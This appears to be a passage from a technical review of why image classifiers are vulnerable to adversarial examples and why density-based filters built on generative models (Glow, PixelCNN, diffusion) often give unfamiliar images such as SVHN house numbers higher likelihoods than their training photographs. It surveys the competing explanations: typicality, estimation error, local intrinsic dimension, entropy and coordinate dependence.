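A larger λ means the class fills a smaller part of the space. For the seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. Even the λ of 0.80 at 32 by 32 implies a box with a volume of about 10^−1,067, compared with 1 for the cube of all images.

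The exact values are uncertain. The calculation needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers turned a few hundred originals per class into at least 30,000 images by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. These altered copies are not a fair sample of all possible images of a seed. But λ is so large that the conclusion would hold even with a considerable error.

With a λ of 0.80, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees adversarial examples only for changes that alter a typical colour value by about half its full range. The attacks in the 2026 study needed changes of around 1% or less, so this kind of geometry can't explain why they succeeded.

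The same study still found that attacks get easier as resolution rises. The researchers trained 192 networks, covering four designs, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and the three collections. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Even for the most robust network at each resolution, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for generated pictures between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. Forcing a particular wrong label took only moderately larger changes.

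For the same networks, the total length of the change grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.7, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Distances between images grow by a factor of about 6 over the same range, so the errors moved closer relative to those distances.

Shafahi and colleagues had found that dimension alone need not have this effect. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels, and proved that this multiplies the distance within which adversarial examples are unavoidable by b. Distances between images grow by the same factor, so the task is fundamentally no harder. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, while hardened networks followed the predicted scaling.

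Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs. Both datasets have about 3,100 dimensions and ten classes, but the networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable. They attribute this to the photographs being more complex.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the interaction of geometry with real data or the design of networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the geometry of rotations to study adversarial examples in convolutional networks that have random weights and so have not learned from any data.

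Part of the effect may come from leaving the manifold. If extra pixels mostly add directions in which real images don't vary, they give an attacker more ways to leave the manifold but few new ways to move along it. The 2026 experiments can't confirm this, since they neither restricted the attacks to the manifold nor measured how far the resulting images were from it.

### Errors under random noise

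A rival explanation starts from the mistakes that networks make on noisy images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples are about as close as these mistakes would lead one to expect. Suppose that we add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of an image, and that the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies. If the classifier's border is flat, the nearest error is at a distance of

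d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse bell-curve function from the spheres theorem. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far. Random noise has to be much larger than an adversarial change because only a tiny part of it points towards the border.

Ford and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks come close to this prediction, even though their borders aren't flat. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most images were near the predicted line. Training on noisy images and adversarial training both increased the tolerable noise and the distance to the nearest error. A hardened MNIST network was an exception, because it resisted small adversarial changes better but did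 no better on noisy images.

Ford and colleagues also show that if any classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The five networks they tested were already close to this limit. The result is an example of concentration of measure, but the concentrated distribution is the added noise, and the distances are measured from noisy images. For clean photographs, the evidence is the resemblance to a flat border.

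This is compatible with the estimates of Prescott and colleagues. The distribution of photographs allows for classifiers whose errors are far from typical photographs, but existing networks misclassify many noisy images, and those mistakes come with nearby adversarial errors. Mistakes on noisy images are hard to reduce. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

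Noisy photographs are off the manifold, and the PixelCNN of Song and colleagues flagged nearly all of them at a much lower noise level. A density model could therefore detect most of the errors that Ford and colleagues describe. But an adversarial example at a distance of 0.23 changes a typical CIFAR-10 colour value by only about one level out of 255. A density model would have to be accurate at that scale to reject the example without also rejecting ordinary photographs.

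## Generative models that find unfamiliar images more likely

A density filter can reject unfamiliar inputs only if its model gives them low density. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with ordinary images from datasets not used in training. Several kinds of generative model gave these images higher densities than the training images, so a density filter would accept them. Later studies found the same effect in newer flows and in diffusion models, although it doesn't appear in every model or for every pair of datasets.

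### House numbers rated above photographs

In their main experiment, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood it assigned to images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from Google Street View. They also trained a Glow on Fashion-MNIST and tested it on MNIST digits. Both datasets in each pair have images of the same size, so their bits per dimension are comparable. Lower values mean the model finds an image more likely.

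| Glow trained on | Its training images | Its own test images | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

House numbers score 1.075 bits per dimension lower than the CIFAR-10 test photographs, or about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 colour values. The model therefore gives a typical house number a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical photograph. Between the digits and the clothing, the gap is 1.125 bits per dimension over 784 values, or 882 bits per image. The whole distribution of likelihoods is higher for the unfamiliar images, so a few extreme images don't explain the averages.

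A Glow trained on house numbers scores 2.057 on SVHN test images, a better fit than the CIFAR-10 model achieves. But a density filter compares images under a single model, and the CIFAR-10 model assigns a higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs.

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently reported the same result for Glow with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, found it in a PixelCNN, which averaged 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.13 on SVHN's house numbers. They also point out that a likelihood model can serve as a lossless compressor, storing an image in about as many bits as its negative base-2 log-likelihood. Their PixelCNN would store a CIFAR-10 image in about 1,200 bytes and an SVHN image in about 820. This makes the result less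 strange, since a plain image can take less space to store even if the compressor was designed for other images.

### How far the effect extends

Nalisnick and colleagues found the effect in other datasets too. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave house numbers higher likelihoods than faces. One trained on ImageNet gave house numbers higher likelihoods than ImageNet images, and did the same by a much smaller margin for CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100. The CIFAR results are less worrying for a filter because both datasets, like most of ImageNet, consist of photographs of everyday things. The researchers also replicated the two main results with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder.

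The effect disappears when the training and unfamiliar datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, as a filter requires, and one trained on MNIST gives images of clothing lower likelihoods than digits. Even a model trained on CIFAR-10 does not give every unfamiliar dataset a higher likelihood. The PixelCNN of Zhang and colleagues averaged 3.33 bits per dimension on CelebA faces, a slightly lower likelihood than on its own test images.

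Artificial images gave the most extreme results. For the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, a uniform mid-grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, while random noise images averaged 15.773. The model gave the grey image a far higher density than an average photograph. It can give unfamiliar inputs low density, but it does so for noise and not for plain images.

Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that chance differences in training might play a part, so they trained five Glow models from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods. The gap hardly changed. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, because images of house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. Choi and colleagues also trained five models but subtracted a penalty for disagreement between them, which did help.

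### Diffusion models and recent work

Diffusion models generate much more realistic images than the models of 2018, but their likelihoods are still unreliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to its own training images. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found the same in a diffusion model and a flow. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tested flow matching, a newer way to train flows that gradually transform noise into images. A diffusion model tested in *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) is the exception.

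These studies report the AUC of likelihood as a detector. A value near 0 means that unfamiliar images almost always have the higher likelihood.

| Study and model | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kamkari and colleagues, flow | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Kamkari and colleagues, diffusion | 0.064 | 0.996 |
| Heng and colleagues, diffusion | 0.091 | not reported |
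| Bomatter and colleagues, flow matching | 0.105 | 0.980 |
| Javid and colleagues, diffusion | 0.545 | 0.635 |

The last row shows neither the reversal nor good detection. In that study, likelihood also worked poorly in the direction that was easy in the other studies, which suggests that its estimates were noisier. The result is weak evidence that diffusion models have overcome the problem, and Javid and colleagues themselves treat likelihood as unreliable.

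The reversal also depends on the unfamiliar dataset. The diffusion model that Kamkari and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST had an AUC of 0.240 against MNIST digits but 0.952 against Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Their flow had an AUC below 0.1 against both. A designer who tests a filter on one unfamiliar dataset therefore learns little about how it will handle another.

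Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, looked for the same pattern within a single dataset. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood under several models, including a PixelCNN, a Glow, a diffusion model and iGPT, which predicts an image one piece at a time. Images with smooth backgrounds and little detail consistently ranked highest.

They then retrained some of the models on a single photograph, the training image that the original models had rated least likely. The new ranking of the test images had a correlation with the original ranking of about 0.95 for iGPT, between 0.84 and 0.89 for Glow, and only 0.13 for the PixelCNN. Even an untrained Glow had a correlation of 0.48. In at least two kinds of model, then, the ranking depends surprisingly little on the training images, although a density filter relies on the ranking to reflect them.

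### The second-order analysis

Nalisnick and colleagues measured the two parts of a flow's log density separately. House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the density of the mapped point but much higher on the volume term, which accounts for stretching and squeezing. The volume term therefore seemed to explain their higher likelihood. To test this, they trained a constant-volume version of Glow, in which the term is the same for every image. House numbers still had a higher likelihood than photographs.

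The constant-volume flow is also simpler to analyse. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated its log density near the average image x₀ by a quadratic function:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + g · (x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀).

Here g is the slope of the log density at x₀, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes its curvature. The next step is to average this expression over the new dataset and over the training data, and subtract. The constant log p(x₀) cancels. If both datasets have the same mean x₀, the slope term vanishes too, which leaves

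average log density of new data − average log density of training data ≈ ½ · trace[ H (Σ_new − Σ_train) ],

where each Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much the values vary and how they vary together.

If the values are uncorrelated, the trace is a sum in which each term multiplies the curvature for one value by the difference in its variance between the two datasets. The log density curves downwards near a peak, so the curvature is negative there. If the new data have a smaller variance, the product is positive and they receive the higher likelihood.

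For the constant-volume Glow, the curvature comes from the bell curve to which the flow maps its data. If s² is the variance of that bell curve, the gap between house numbers and photographs is approximately

[ α₁²(61.9 − 49.6) + α₂²(59.2 − 52.7) + α₃²(68.1 − 53.6) ] / (2s²).

The numbers in brackets are the variances of the three colour channels, summed over all 1,024 pixels, with the CIFAR-10 figure first in each pair. The α's depend on the network's learned weights, but they appear only as squares, and all three differences are positive, so the result can't be negative whatever the weights are. This would explain why the gap lasted throughout training and why averaging five models didn't remove it. Replacing the bell curve with another common choice, such as a Laplace distribution, would not change the sign.

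### A bell curve that accepts the wrong data

The formula is exact for a standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, because its log density is a quadratic function. Suppose that the training data follow this curve, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the model has learned it perfectly. The new data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9. Their average log density is then higher by

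½ × 3,072 × (1 − 0.81) ≈ 292,

or about 421 bits. The log densities of the training data have a standard deviation of only about 39, so almost every new point has a higher density than almost every training point. A threshold that refuses 5% of the training data will accept practically all the new data.

If the new data instead have a standard deviation of 1.1, their average log density is about 323 lower, and the same threshold rejects almost all of them. So here too, the rule rejects data that are more spread out than the training data but accepts data that are less spread out.

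Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by greying images, which shrinks the variance by moving every colour value closer to the middle of its range. Greying raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers. Bomatter and colleagues got a similar result with their newer model. When they changed the contrast of CIFAR-10 photographs using a standard set of image corruptions, the AUC was 0.19, so the corrupted photographs usually had higher likelihoods than the clean ones.

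### What the analysis assumes

A quadratic approximation is accurate only near x₀, and most images look very different from the average image. The means of the two datasets also differ by up to 38 of 255 colour levels. The formula for Glow assumes that colour values are uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually very similar.

A constant-volume Glow repeatedly shifts half of the values by amounts that a neural network computes from the other half. As a further simplification, the derivation ignores how these shifts change with the input, so it leaves out much of what the flow learns about how pixels depend on one another. The result therefore holds for any weights in the simplified formula, but not necessarily in every real constant-volume flow. The formula also does not cover the original Glow, whose volume term varies from image to image.

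*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (Just and Ghosal, 2019) describes models that don't show the effect on CIFAR-10. The simplest was a single bell curve fitted to the photographs, including all correlations between colour values. Its average log density was 5,060 for CIFAR-10 test images and about −199,300 for house numbers, and its likelihood separated the two sets perfectly (an AUC of 1.0). Two masked autoregressive flows, which use plain neural networks instead of the convolutional ones in Glow, did the same.

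Their bell curve is a useful counterexample because it is itself a constant-volume flow (one fixed linear map turns it into a standard bell curve), and the quadratic formula is exact for it. House numbers have a smaller variance than photographs in each colour channel, but along some combinations of pixels they must lie much farther from the average photograph than photographs do. If photographs hardly vary in those directions, the log density drops steeply there. The formula for Glow omits this effect because it is based on the assumption that colour values are uncorrelated.

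Nalisnick and colleagues summed up their explanation by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Just and Ghosal object that this describes each value separately, not the shape of the data as a whole. A small ball in the hole of a doughnut has the same mean as the doughnut and a smaller variance in every coordinate, yet the two don't overlap. Their own models were less successful on Fashion-MNIST, where the single Gaussian had an AUC of 0.865 against MNIST digits and the most complex flow they tested was no better than chance.

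Lu and colleagues tested the variance explanation by adding very faint random noise to house numbers. The noise raised the variance of the colour values only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10. Even so, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 now gave the house numbers lower likelihoods than photographs. Kim and Yoon (2026) found much the same in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. The AUC was close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, or 2.5 of 255 colour levels.

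Lu and colleagues conclude that differences in variance can't explain the effect and that a quadratic approximation is too coarse. The experiment rules out an explanation based only on the variance of each colour value. It is weaker evidence against the general formula, because random noise adds variance in every direction, including those in which natural images hardly vary. If the log density curves steeply in those directions, even a tiny increase in variance can lower it by thousands of bits.

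### What a density filter accepts

The density rule accepts unfamiliar inputs with high density because it has only a lower cut-off. The flow that Kamkari and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gives an image of a house number, on average, a higher density than about 94% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The ranking procedure of Song and colleagues would therefore give house numbers an average p-value of about 0.94, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The classifier would then have to mislabel them as animals or vehicles.

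Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this. With Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model, a threshold strict enough to reject a typical house-number image, about 2.4 bits per dimension, would also reject most CIFAR-10 photographs.

An attacker who only needs the classifier to make some mistake could submit a picture of a house number or a blank grey square, without knowing anything about the classifier or the filter. Damaged photographs can also pass the filter. In Bomatter and colleagues' tests, blurring gave an AUC of 0.20, so a blurred photograph usually had a higher likelihood than a clean one, even though it has less of the detail a classifier might need.

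Random noise, by contrast, lowers a photograph's likelihood. In the same tests, likelihood detected noisy photographs with an AUC of 1.00. Song and colleagues found that the usual adversarial perturbations also lower the likelihood, so a density filter can still catch many ordinary adversarial examples made from photographs.

The filter may do worse when the attacker starts from a plainer image. The log-likelihood of a typical house-number image is about 3,300 bits higher than that of a typical photograph, and a perturbation has to lower it by that much before the filter will react. The noise experiments suggest that random noise of only one or two colour levels would be enough to do this, but an adversarial change can be that small.

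House numbers and on-manifold adversarial examples both get past a density filter, but for different reasons. House numbers are not part of the CIFAR-10 distribution. Just and Ghosal trained a network with only three hidden units to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, and it classified more than 95% of each set correctly. Kamkari and colleagues note that models trained on photographs never generate house numbers, despite giving them high densities. A different model or a different score might therefore reject them. Neither would help with an ordinary photograph of a ship that the classifier mistakes for a truck, because that photograph does belong to the distribution.

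## Why high density does not mean familiar

Researchers disagree about why a model trained on photographs gives images of house numbers a higher density than photographs. If the trained model is inaccurate, better training might make the density rule work. If even the true density would rank house numbers above photographs, the rule is based on a mistaken idea of what is unfamiliar. Much of the disagreement is about whether the true distribution of photographs gives house numbers any density at all.

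### Typical samples lie far from the peak

A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin. The density falls with the distance r from the origin, in proportion to e^(−r²/2), but the volume at that distance grows in proportion to r^3,071. Their product peaks at a distance of about √3,072, or 55.4, and nearly all samples lie within 2 units of that distance. The log density there is 3,072/2 = 1,536 lower than at the origin, yet fewer than one sample in 10 trillion lies within 50 units of the origin.

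If the origin stands for a plain grey image, that image has the highest density of all, but no sample ever looks like it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that trained generative models behave the same way. Their model of Fashion-MNIST gave an all-black image a higher density than any other input they tried, but they never saw it generate one. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from the same observation.

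On this view, a familiar input is one whose density is about average for ordinary inputs. Let H be the entropy of the distribution, which is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples. An input x belongs to the typical set if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. For the bell curve, this condition becomes ½ · |3,072 − r²| ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell at a distance of about 55.4 from the origin.

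### The typicality test

Nobody can write down the typical set of a neural network, so Nalisnick and colleagues test for membership using only the model's likelihoods:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training set to estimate H.
2. Average −log p(x) over a batch of M new inputs, and take the absolute difference from H.
3. Draw many batches of M inputs from ordinary data kept out of training, calculate the same difference for each, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile.
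4. Refuse the new batch if its difference exceeds the threshold.

For a single input (M = 1), this test is a density rule that rejects densities below one cut-off or above another. In the earlier example, bell-curve data with a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1 has an average log density 292 above the average for ordinary inputs. About 99% of ordinary inputs have a log density within 101 of that average, so the test rejects practically all of the narrower data.

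But the test reduces each input to one number. A point with one coordinate of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros lies at the right distance from the origin and passes, although no sample looks like it. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with real images. A Glow model trained on CelebA faces assigned CIFAR photographs nearly the same likelihoods as faces. The average for the photographs was even closer to H than the average for new faces, so no threshold could reject the photographs and accept the faces.

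The typicality test also rejects some ordinary inputs. In experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, the images with the worst typicality scores were real CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

### Whether the typical set is the right region

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. They consider sequences of independent zeros and ones in which each entry has a 75% chance of being a one. A typical sequence of 100 entries has about 75 ones. The sequence of 100 ones is not typical, but it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones.

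Replacing one sequence in the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size that holds slightly more probability. If being outside a small set with nearly all the probability were a reason to reject an input, it would be an equally good reason to reject the sequence that was replaced.

The bell curve has the same ambiguity. The density rule accepts a whole ball, including the centre, while the typicality test accepts only the shell. The centre contains almost none of the probability and almost none of the ball's volume, since a ball of radius 53 has only about 10⁻⁹⁷ of the volume of a ball of radius 57. A designer therefore has reason to reject the centre only if they expect strange inputs there. House numbers and grey squares make that expectation sensible, but it comes from experience with strange inputs, not from the distribution of ordinary ones.

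### The case for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models misestimate the density of house numbers. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples, so house numbers should have zero density under it. Any positive threshold on the true density would then reject every house number.

The usual checks on a generative model can easily miss such an error. Suppose the ordinary data consist of a million equally probable images, and 10,000 strange images never occur. A model assigns 99% of the probability equally among the ordinary images and 1% equally among the strange ones. Each ordinary image then has a probability of 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ and each strange one 10⁻⁶, so every strange image ranks above every ordinary one. Yet the average log probability of the ordinary images is only slightly lower than under the true distribution,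 at −13.8255 instead of −13.8155. If there are only 100 strange images, assigning them 0.01% of the probability is enough to rank them above the ordinary ones, and the model will generate a strange image about once in 10,000 samples.

The same reasoning applies to Glow, which gave house numbers a density about 2^3,300 times that of photographs. In 3,072 dimensions, a region less than 47% as wide as another in every direction has a volume smaller by more than that factor. If house numbers occupy a region that much smaller than photographs do, Glow can give them this density and still almost never generate one. The true sizes of the two regions are unknown, but Zhang and colleagues point out that far more pixel combinations produce textured images than smooth ones.

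Ordinary training does little to remove the error. It maximises the likelihood of the training images, which penalises a model heavily for giving them too little density but only lightly for spreading some density elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN with an added penalty on the density of unfamiliar images. The likelihood of ordinary images remained high, so this type of model can reach a better solution than ordinary training finds.

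They also argue that if house numbers did belong to the distribution of photographs, a worse model could be a better detector. To demonstrate this, they treated one trained Glow as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 images drawn from it. The second model fitted new samples less well than the true model (3.67 bits per dimension versus 3.45), yet it separated those samples from CelebA faces slightly better (an AUC of 0.98 versus 0.96). This consequence is awkward for anyone who believes the distributions overlap, but it isn't impossible, so it is only weak evidence against overlap.

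Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the true distributions of training data and unfamiliar data overlap. Kamkari and colleagues agree that they probably don't, but reject poor fit as the reason models give unfamiliar data higher likelihoods. Their flow, trained on Fashion-MNIST, gave MNIST digits higher likelihoods than images the flow itself had generated. A model by definition describes the distribution of its own samples perfectly, so unfamiliar data can get higher likelihoods without any estimation error.

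That is correct, but it concerns the model's distribution, which gives digits high density. It doesn't show whether the true distribution of clothing images does too. If the true density of digits is zero, the flow assigns them the wrong density even if its samples look perfect.

### High density in a thin region

Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can give an input high density and still never generate anything like it. The density must be confined to a region that is extremely thin in some directions. Their example is a model in three dimensions that consists of two bell curves, far apart:

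| | Ordinary data | Strange data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | σ, σ, ε | ε, σ, ε |
| Directions with real variation | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the probability | 1 − δ | δ |

The density at the centre of a three-dimensional bell curve is its share of the probability, divided by (2π)^(3/2) times the product of the three standard deviations. Take σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 1%. Then

density at the ordinary centre = 0.99 / (15.75 × 0.001) ≈ 63

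density at the strange centre = 0.01 / (15.75 × 0.000001) ≈ 635.

Only one sample in 100 comes from the strange centre, but the density there is about ten times that on the ordinary curve, because the curve's probability is 99 times as large but spread over 1,000 times the volume.

Each missing direction multiplies the density by another factor of σ/ε, so the effect can be enormous for images. If the strange region is ten times narrower than the ordinary one in each of 100 directions, the factor is 10¹⁰⁰. The model could give the strange region only 10⁻⁵⁰ of the probability, so little that no one would ever see a sample from it, and its density would still be about 10⁵⁰ times higher than the ordinary region's.

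The number of directions in which data vary around a point is the local intrinsic dimension. It determines how quickly the probability inside a small ball grows with the ball's radius. In the example, the probabilities are about:

| Radius of the ball | Around the ordinary centre | Around the strange centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.008% |
| 0.1 | 0.49% | 0.08% |

Increasing the radius of a ball tenfold multiplies the probability inside it by about 100 if it is centred on the ordinary point, which has two directions of variation, and by 10 if it is centred on the strange one, which has one. Density describes only the limit as the ball's radius shrinks to zero, so Kamkari and colleagues judge an input by both its density and its estimated local dimension.

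This also explains why the effect is one-sided. If unfamiliar data vary in more directions than the training data, a model can't give them high density without also giving them a lot of probability, and it would then generate them. So a model trained on house numbers can't give photographs high density without also generating photographs.

Simple but ordinary images can also have low dimension and high density. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) gives the log densities of 50,000 ImageNet test images under a single model. The greyscale images form a separate group with much higher densities than the colour images. Each of their pixels has three equal colour values, so they can vary in at most a third as many directions as colour images. They are still part of ImageNet, so it would be a mistake for a filter to reject them.

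The explanation is also incomplete, because a model could put extra density on countless other thin regions. Kamkari and colleagues recognise that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the error just happened to fall on digits and house numbers, and they cite research on what flows learn from images to explain why it does.

### Local pixel patterns

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and that much of what they learn isn't specific to the training set. House numbers, like photographs, have neighbouring pixels of similar colour. They are also smoother than photographs, so a model that predicts each pixel from those around it will predict them easily. Changing the flow's internal layers made it learn more about the content of the images.

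Such small-scale patterns can outweigh content in a bell curve that is wide in some directions and narrow in others, like the one in the theory of Xiao and colleagues. A point k standard deviations from the centre in one direction has a log density k²/2 below the peak, so each direction lowers the log density of a typical sample by ½ on average, however narrow the direction is. If photographs have 20 wide directions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimated for a CIFAR-10 class, and 3,052 narrow ones, the narrow directions account for 1,526 of the average total drop of 1,536. The wide directions account for only 10, although they carry most of the visible differences between photographs.

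An image that matches the average in every narrow direction loses none of the 1,526 in log density that a typical photograph loses there. Even if it lies 12 standard deviations from the average in each of the 20 wide directions, its log density is only 1,440 below the peak, so it still has a higher density than a typical photograph. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) likewise attributes flows' high likelihoods on unfamiliar data to directions of low variance.

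The reversal can also occur in PixelCNNs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models, so the work on flows can't explain every case by itself. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that these models have a similar bias but did not establish it. The bell-curve example suggests that the bias doesn't depend on the kind of network, since it appears even when the model describes its training data perfectly.

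### The role of entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a more general account. If Q is the distribution of the new data and p the model's density, then

average log p over Q = −D(Q‖p) − H(Q).

Here D(Q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model fits Q and is zero for a perfect fit. H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which is lower when the data are less spread out. The model can fit the new data badly and still assign them a high average log density if H(Q) is low enough.

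The bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9 has an entropy 324 lower than that of the standard curve, but its divergence from the standard curve is only 32. Subtracting the divergence from the entropy gap gives the narrower inputs' advantage of 292 in average log density. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also prove that when the average advantage is large and log densities don't vary too much, most individual inputs from the narrower distribution have a higher density than ordinary ones. Their bound implies that at least 97% of the narrower inputs in this example would have a higher density than an independently drawn ordinary input.

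The formula is an identity, so it can't be wrong where it applies, but it doesn't explain why the divergence is finite for real models. If house numbers lie entirely outside the true distribution of photographs, a perfect model would have an infinite divergence from them, and their average log density would be minus infinity, however low their entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that real models don't behave like this, and that poor fit may be part of the problem. They haven't measured the two terms for real images, because entropy is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

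Kim and Yoon regard their experiment with faint noise as evidence for the role of entropy, since adding noise to images of house numbers raises their entropy and removes the reversal. But the noise also makes the images fit the model worse. The likelihood reflects only the sum of the two effects, so the experiment can't separate them.

### A change of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density is the wrong measure even if the model is perfect, because it depends on how someone chooses to record the data. Suppose x is a waiting time with density e^(−x) for x ≥ 0, so short waits are the most common. A density rule that refuses 5% of ordinary inputs refuses waits longer than 3.00.

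Now record each wait by its percentile instead, using the cumulative distribution function u = 1 − e^(−x). A wait of 3.00 becomes 0.95. Nothing is lost, since anyone can recover x from u. To get the new density, divide the old one by the rate at which the new coordinate changes:

density of u = e^(−x) / (du/dx) = e^(−x) / e^(−x) = 1.

Every value of u between 0 and 1 has the same density, so a density threshold accepts all waits or none. The typicality test cannot distinguish between waits either, because −log p(u) and the entropy of u are both 0, which makes every wait perfectly typical.

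Another choice of coordinate reverses the ranking. If z = 1 − e^(−2x), the density of z is e^x/2, which rises from 0.5 for a wait of zero to about 10 for a wait of 3. The same 5% rule now rejects waits shorter than 0.051 and accepts all longer ones.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that such maps also exist in many dimensions, for any distribution with a positive density over a region without holes or dents. The map makes the density uniform by replacing each coordinate with its percentile given the coordinates before it. Requiring a standard representation, such as the bell curve to which a flow maps its images, does not avoid the problem, because in two or more dimensions a map can swap an ordinary point with an outlier and leave the overall distribution unchanged.

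Moderate changes in how images are represented can also have large effects on their density. Cameras usually store brightness as roughly the square root of the light received. On a scale from 0 to 1, the square root has a slope of 2.5 at a light level of 0.04 and 0.625 at 0.64. Changing from light levels to stored values therefore lowers the density of a dark image relative to a bright one by a factor of 4 for each colour value. Over 3,072 values, this adds up to 6,144 bits, nearly twice the gap between house numbers and photographs.

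### What a fixed representation assumes

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, no continuous and reversible change of representation should affect whether an input counts as an anomaly. They take this principle from classification, where a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat in any file format.

The principle is reasonable for classification because each object keeps its label. For unlabelled data it may be too strong. By the paper's own result, some map swaps two points and leaves the distribution unchanged. A rule that follows the principle and uses only the distribution must therefore treat those two points alike. Since this holds for any two points inside the region, the rule must either accept or reject every point there. A designer who wants a useful rule has to give up the principle or supply information that the distribution doesn't contain.

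Using density in a fixed representation such as pixel space can be defended if the designer has a reason to trust distances and volumes there. Pixel values are not arbitrary, because images whose values differ slightly usually look alike. Le Lan and Dinh's example of coloured pixels shows how that trust can fail. Nearly all pixels have one of a wide range of near-black colours, about one in 1,001 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels as the odd ones, but a density rule would refuse only the dark grey, because white takes up so little of the colour space that its density is the same as that of the near-black colours.

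Zhang and colleagues argue instead that a change of coordinates can rearrange densities only where they are positive. An input whose true density is zero has zero density in every representation, so a perfect model would still reject images of house numbers if they lie outside the distribution of photographs. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere.

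The coordinate argument is true but doesn't help much in the case of house numbers. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of one colour level, and that even the photograph closest to a certain house number differs from it by 20 levels in a typical colour value. The log density contributed by that photograph is then about ½ × 3,072 × 20², or 614,000, lower at the house number than at the photograph itself. For a typical noisy photograph, the drop is only 1,536. A change of coordinates would have to be far more extreme than a camera's brightness curve to reverse such a gap. The argument is much stronger for inputs within the distribution, where densities differ less.

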